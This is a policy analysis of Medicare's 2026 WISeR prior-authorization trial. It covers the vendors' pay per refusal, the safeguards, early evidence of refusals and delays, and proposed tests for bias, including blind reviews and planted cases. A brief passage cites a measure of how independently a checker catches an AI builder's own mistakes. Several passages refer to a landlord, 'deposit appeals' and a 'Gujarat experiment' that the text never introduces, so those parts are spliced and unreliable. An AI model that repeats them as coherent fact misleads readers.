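*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the trial covers 13 services in its first year. These include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the selected treatments in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). CMS excludes emergency care and treatments whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

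CMS assigned one company to each state. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The doctor sends the company a request with the patient's medical records.
2. The company checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
3. Before refusing, one of the company's own clinicians must review the request and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules.
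4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and can ask to discuss it with a company clinician who knows the specialty.
5. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway. Medicare then denies the bill, and the doctor or patient can appeal.

The design of the last step makes formal appeals rare. Nobody can appeal the refusal itself, only the unpaid bill that follows treatment. A patient who goes without the injection has no bill to appeal, although the doctor can still resubmit the request.

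### Who gains from a refusal

| Person or body | If the refusal stands | If the company approves the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Earns a share of the typical price | Earns nothing and still pays for the review |
| Company's clinician | Employer earns money | Employer earns nothing |
| Doctor | Loses the fee | Earns the fee |
| Patient | Goes without the treatment | Gets the treatment, with its risks |
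| CMS | Keeps most of the money saved, and its trial looks successful | Pays for the treatment |

Coverage reviews exist because doctors have a financial stake in the care they order. Yaver (2026) notes in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that traditional Medicare pays for each service, which can encourage doctors to order more care. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. KFF attributes most of that growth to higher prices, but government inspectors also reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. A doctor who complains about a refusal may be right about the patient but also stands to lose a fee.

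Even a successful request can burden patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. When he arrived in February, he learned that he needed approval first. He had to come back about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving.

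A judge with the company's stake would have to step aside. The stake resembles that of the Ohio mayor in *Tumey*, who received his costs only when he convicted a defendant. It also resembles the conflict in *MetLife v. Glenn*, though MetLife kept its own money when it denied a claim, while a WISeR company earns a share of Medicare's.

The rule of necessity wouldn't help the companies, because Medicare has other reviewers. Regional contractors process its bills and were already handling advance approval for a few other treatments. CMS covers the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed out in May 2026 that these contractors must follow the companies' decisions under WISeR.

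The best argument for paying companies a share of the savings is that it gives them a reason to look for waste. Contractors who only recover their costs have no such reason, and they used to review only a small percentage of bills before payment. But there are other ways to reduce spending. In *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the Federal Register notice that announced WISeR, CMS cites an earlier scheme that required advance approval from the ordinary contractors for routine ambulance journeys. That scheme cut spending without any measured harm to quality or access.

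The company employs the clinician who confirms each refusal, so the clinician isn't an independent overseer. CMS also has a stake, because it designed the trial, chose the companies, audits them, and will help decide whether the trial has worked.

### What a refusal earns

CMS calculates the payment for each refusal like this:

Payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

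The *regional benchmark* is what Medicare typically spends on a visit that includes the treatment, based on bills it paid in that state over the previous twelve months. The *discount*, which allows for savings Medicare was making anyway, is the share of bills for that treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The *payment rate* is 25 percent, although Courthouse News quoted an earlier figure of up to 20 percent. The *quality multiplier* depends on a score for measures such as accuracy and speed. It is 100 percent for a score of 85 or more, 95 percent for 60 to 84, and 90 percent for anything lower.

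If the benchmark is $4,000 and the payment rate is 25 percent, a refusal earns the company $1,000, ignoring the discount and any quality reduction. If the company loses the payment on 5 percent of its wrong refusals to reversals, a wrong refusal earns $950 on average, before the cost of the review. At a payment rate of 15 percent, it would earn $570.

The company therefore earns $1,000 for a correct refusal, $950 for a wrong one and nothing for an approval, so it gains far more from refusing than from being right. The amounts are much larger for more expensive treatments. According to KFF, nerve stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, and a quarter of that is $4,300.

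CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against wrong refusals:

- **One payment per patient and treatment.** The company can't earn more by refusing the same request five times, and it pays for each extra review itself. There seems to be a gap, however. The participant guide treats a request made more than 120 days after the first decision as new for payment purposes, so a second refusal could apparently earn a second payment.
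- **Repayment.** The company earns nothing if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days, or if an appeal over the bill succeeds. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling the payments, and takes money back if an appeal succeeds later.
- **Audits.** CMS checks whether decisions follow the coverage rules. The results affect the quality score, and CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the trial.

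The effect of each safeguard on the $950 depends on how often anyone discovers a mistake and what happens then:

| Arrangement | Average earnings from a wrong refusal |
|---|---|
| 5 percent of wrong refusals reversed | $950 |
| The same, with the worst quality score | $855 |
| Half of wrong refusals reversed | $500 |
| 5 percent reversed, and auditors re-check a random 20 percent and take back the payment for each mistake | $760 |
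| The same re-checks, plus a $4,000 penalty for each mistake the auditors find | A loss of $40 |

Repayment would affect the company's profit most if more patients and doctors successfully contested refusals. But only a penalty can make a wrong refusal lose the company money, because with repayment alone the worst result is that it earns nothing. Removal from the trial would be a very large penalty, so audits could be the strongest safeguard if they catch mistakes and CMS is willing to act on them.

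The quality score deters wrong refusals less than it appears to, although it applies to every refusal in the quarter. A company with 5,000 refusals worth $1,000 each would lose $500,000 if its score fell to the lowest band, but it could earn that back with about 585 more wrong refusals.

Human review also adds a cost to each refusal, because refusals require a clinician and approvals don't. If a clinician spends twenty minutes on a case at $120 an hour, the review costs $40, which is small compared with $950.

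### Evidence from the first ten months

Much of what is known about the trial comes from records that CMS did not volunteer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them in March 2026 and has been publishing them since September. In the first three months, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests. EFF found that one of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more requests than it approved. By comparison, private insurers refused 12 to 18 percent of standard requests in 2025, according to a KFF analysis covered in 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026).

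That comparison makes Virtix look worse than it should. Insurers require approval for many kinds of care, while CMS chose treatments for WISeR that it already suspected doctors of overusing. Companies can also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents, which are common when a system is new. But KFF found that Washington had the lowest use of these treatments among the six states in 2024, at 24 in every 1,000 Medicare patients compared with 43 in Arizona, so unusually heavy overuse is not an obvious explanation for the refusals.

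Refusal rates will become harder to interpret over time. Since July, companies have been able to exempt doctors from review if they made at least ten requests and had 90 percent of them approved. As these doctors are exempted, the refusal rate among the rest will rise even if the reviewers' standards don't change.

Patients have also waited far longer than three days. According to the records, one request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey by Washington State's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Hospitals lose income when patients wait, so they also have a stake in these reports.

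Long waits are bad for patients, but they are weak evidence of a profit motive, because a company earns nothing until it refuses a request. A rushed start is a better explanation. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. A company that cared only about refusals probably wouldn't have planned to start that way, though Innovaccer also said it had no other option.

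CMS noticed many of these problems itself. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that it sent to four of the six companies between January and March, which became public on 27 October:

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Accepted "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
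| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after a month's extension | None in the released records |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems that it said did not affect clinical reviews |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |

CMS questioned the refusals themselves only in the Virtix letter, where it asked about a pattern but did not find that the decisions were wrong. Still, CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments, and the letters are some evidence that it was willing to confront its own contractors even though it has a stake in the trial's success.

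In a legal decision in May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice announcing WISeR before the notice took effect. One reason was that the notice gave decisions to companies whose pay depends on reducing Medicare's spending, which could change the results. But GAO had to judge the potential effects in advance, and it called the ultimate effect on coverage decisions "unclear" in its decision, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026).

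The best data on what happened to treatment come from a study that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published in JAMA, a medical journal, in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the unadjusted changes:

| Treatments | Six WISeR states | Other states |
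|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | Down 7% | Up 14% |
| Other WISeR treatments | Down 22% | Down 4% |
| Treatments CMS planned to include but did not | Down 2% | Up 5% |

If doctors in the six states had become more cautious for some other reason, use of the treatments in the last row should also have fallen sharply, but the study found no significant change. Advance approval therefore probably caused much of the drop. The effect weakened between the first and second quarters, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted or because postponed treatments went ahead.

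University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* acknowledges that the study couldn't determine whether patients needed the care they didn't get. The study also couldn't separate the effect of the companies' pay from the effect of requiring approval. Doctors who don't want to fill in forms may stop offering injections regardless of who reads the forms, and the ambulance scheme reduced spending with reviewers who had no share in the savings. Medicare's own spending will be an even worse guide, because CMS also changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide in January and expects that change to cut spending on them by nearly 90 percent.

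None of this evidence compares reviewers who have the stake with reviewers who don't on the same kinds of request. Four tests would come closer to making that comparison.

### Assigning requests at random

Because only one company reviews requests in each state, nobody can tell whether a high refusal rate in Washington comes from Virtix or from the requests that Washington's doctors send. CMS could find out by sending a random half of the state's requests to Virtix and the other half to the regional contractor, which earns the same whether it approves or refuses. With enough requests, the two halves would involve similar patients, doctors and paperwork, so a clear difference in refusal rates would have to come from the reviewers.

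The number of requests needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. Suppose one group of reviewers refuses 53 percent and the other 40 percent. The usual formula gives:

Requests per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.53 − 0.40)² ≈ 227

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the groups were the same, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The products in the next bracket measure how much each group's result varies by chance.

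For companies that refuse thousands of requests in a quarter, 454 is very few. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more, about 1,530 per group to tell 45 percent from 40 percent. The number also rises if CMS assigns whole clinics instead of single requests, because requests from the same clinic tend to be similar. With ten requests per clinic and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the original 227 per group becomes about 430. A landlord with 150 deposit decisions a year couldn't run this test alone, but the vendor could pool decisions from many landlords.

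A difference between Virtix and the contractor might come from better software or stricter training rather than pay. To isolate the effect of pay, CMS could give Virtix a flat fee for a random half of clinics and the usual share for the rest, and tell the company which clinics are in each group. The Gujarat experiment allowed a similar comparison between the same auditing firms' reports under the old and new rules.

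This second version could miss a bias that affects every case. If Virtix had tuned its software to refuse more often, and used the same settings for both halves, the refusal rates would match and both would be too high. The comparison with the contractor could reveal this, so it makes sense to run both versions.

### Blind second reviews

A refusal rate doesn't show which refusals were wrong. Finding the wrong ones requires clinicians on fixed pay to decide a sample of the same requests again, without seeing the company's decision or the software's recommendation. Neither the company nor the doctor who made the request should choose these clinicians, just as neither chooses the reviewers when a private insurer's refusal goes to outside review.

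The sample must include approvals as well as refusals, because refusals alone can't distinguish a careless company from a biased one. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests and refuses 5,300. Neutral reviewers look at 200 of the refusals and would have approved 40. They also look at 200 of the approvals and would have refused 10. At those rates, the company wrongly refused about 1,060 requests and wrongly approved about 235. The neutral reviewers would have refused about 4,475 requests, or 45 percent, compared with the company's 53 percent.

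If the company had made about 1,060 mistakes in each direction, the refusal rate would have been right overall. Many patients would still have received the wrong answer, but the problem would be poor work, which training or better software might fix.

Honest clinicians often disagree about whether an injection is justified. Two of them should therefore review each file separately, to show how often reviewers disagree when neither has a stake in the decision. The sample should also include decisions by the regional contractor. If the reviewers disagree with its refusals as often as with Virtix's, the way Virtix is paid probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

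CMS's audits may already do some of this testing. In June, Democratic lawmakers asked the agency for the audit results and the number of overturned refusals (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). For the audits to count as a test of bias, CMS would have to publish how many approvals the auditors checked and whether they knew the company's answer beforehand.

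### Planted cases with known answers

CMS could also send the companies invented requests. A panel of clinicians would adapt old files and keep only those on which every member agreed. CMS would supply patient numbers that work in the system but belong to nobody, so no real patient would have to wait because of the test. The cases would need to look ordinary and arrive through the normal channels, since a company that recognised them could take special care with them.

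Planted cases are particularly useful for testing the clinicians who confirm refusals. Suppose their queue includes 100 requests that clearly meet the rules but carry a false recommendation to refuse, and 100 that clearly don't but carry a false recommendation to approve. Clinicians who merely trust the software too much will follow both kinds of bad advice about equally often. If they confirm 40 of the wrong refusals but only 10 of the wrong approvals, they are leaning toward the mistake that saves their employer money. The financial stake is one possible reason, but some clinicians may think that unnecessary surgery is the worse mistake. Giving the same 200 cases to clinicians on fixed pay would help distinguish between these explanations.

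A related ratio measures how independent the clinician's check is. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes it for software that AI models both write and test. It is the checker's miss rate on the builder's own mistakes divided by its miss rate on mistakes that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to miss the same things. If WISeR clinicians overlooked 30 percent of the software's real mistakes but only 15 percent of planted ones, the ratio would be 2, and the two reviews would offer much less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

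The payment formula allows one more test, which needs no invented patients. CMS recalculates the benchmark for each treatment every quarter. If the benchmark fell by half while the coverage rules and the requests stayed the same, a neutral reviewer would refuse about as often as before. A drop in refusals would suggest that the payment had influenced the reviewer's decisions.

### Correcting reversal rates

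As with the deposit appeals, the reversal rate leaves out mistakes that nobody contests. A random sample of uncontested refusals can fill the gap.

Suppose a company refuses 10,000 requests. Doctors contest 400, and 300 of those are later approved. Blind reviewers then examine 200 of the 9,600 uncontested refusals and find 30 wrong, or 15 percent. At that rate, about 1,440 of the 9,600 would be wrong. Adding the 300 reversals gives 1,740 wrong refusals, so the company's error rate is about 17 percent. With a sample of only 200, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 13 to 22 percent.

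The payment calculation assumed that 5 percent of wrong refusals are reversed. If 300 of 1,740 are reversed, as in the numbers above, the rate is 17 percent, and a wrong refusal earns about $830 on average instead of $950.

Not every reversal corrects a mistake. If the doctor forgot to attach a scan and sent it the following week, the first refusal may have been right under the rules. Companies should therefore record whether they reversed a refusal on the original file or after receiving new evidence, and only refusals reversed on the original file should count as errors. An unusually high number of refusals over missing documents would still be worth investigating, because those refusals save the company just as much money if the doctor gives up.

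### Who should run the tests

CMS controls the data, so none of this can happen without the agency. But an agency that wants its trial to succeed shouldn't choose the second reviewers by itself. EFF lists contracts for evaluating WISeR among the released records, and an evaluator who hopes for more work from CMS has some reason to be lenient. It would be safer for GAO or a similar body to select the second reviewers and publish their results, with CMS supplying the files.

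The blind review would cost little. If two clinicians each spend half an hour per file on 400 files, at $150 an hour, the review costs $60,000, as much as the companies would earn from 60 refusals in the $4,000 example.

Time may be shorter, because the law that funds the government, including WISeR, expires on 11 December 2026. A House committee approved a ban on funding the trial in June. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but control of both chambers changes in January. If Congress stops WISeR, there will be no new requests to assign at random. Blinded reviewers could still review the old ones, so CMS should preserve the complete files, including the software's recommendation and the time each clinician spent before confirming it.
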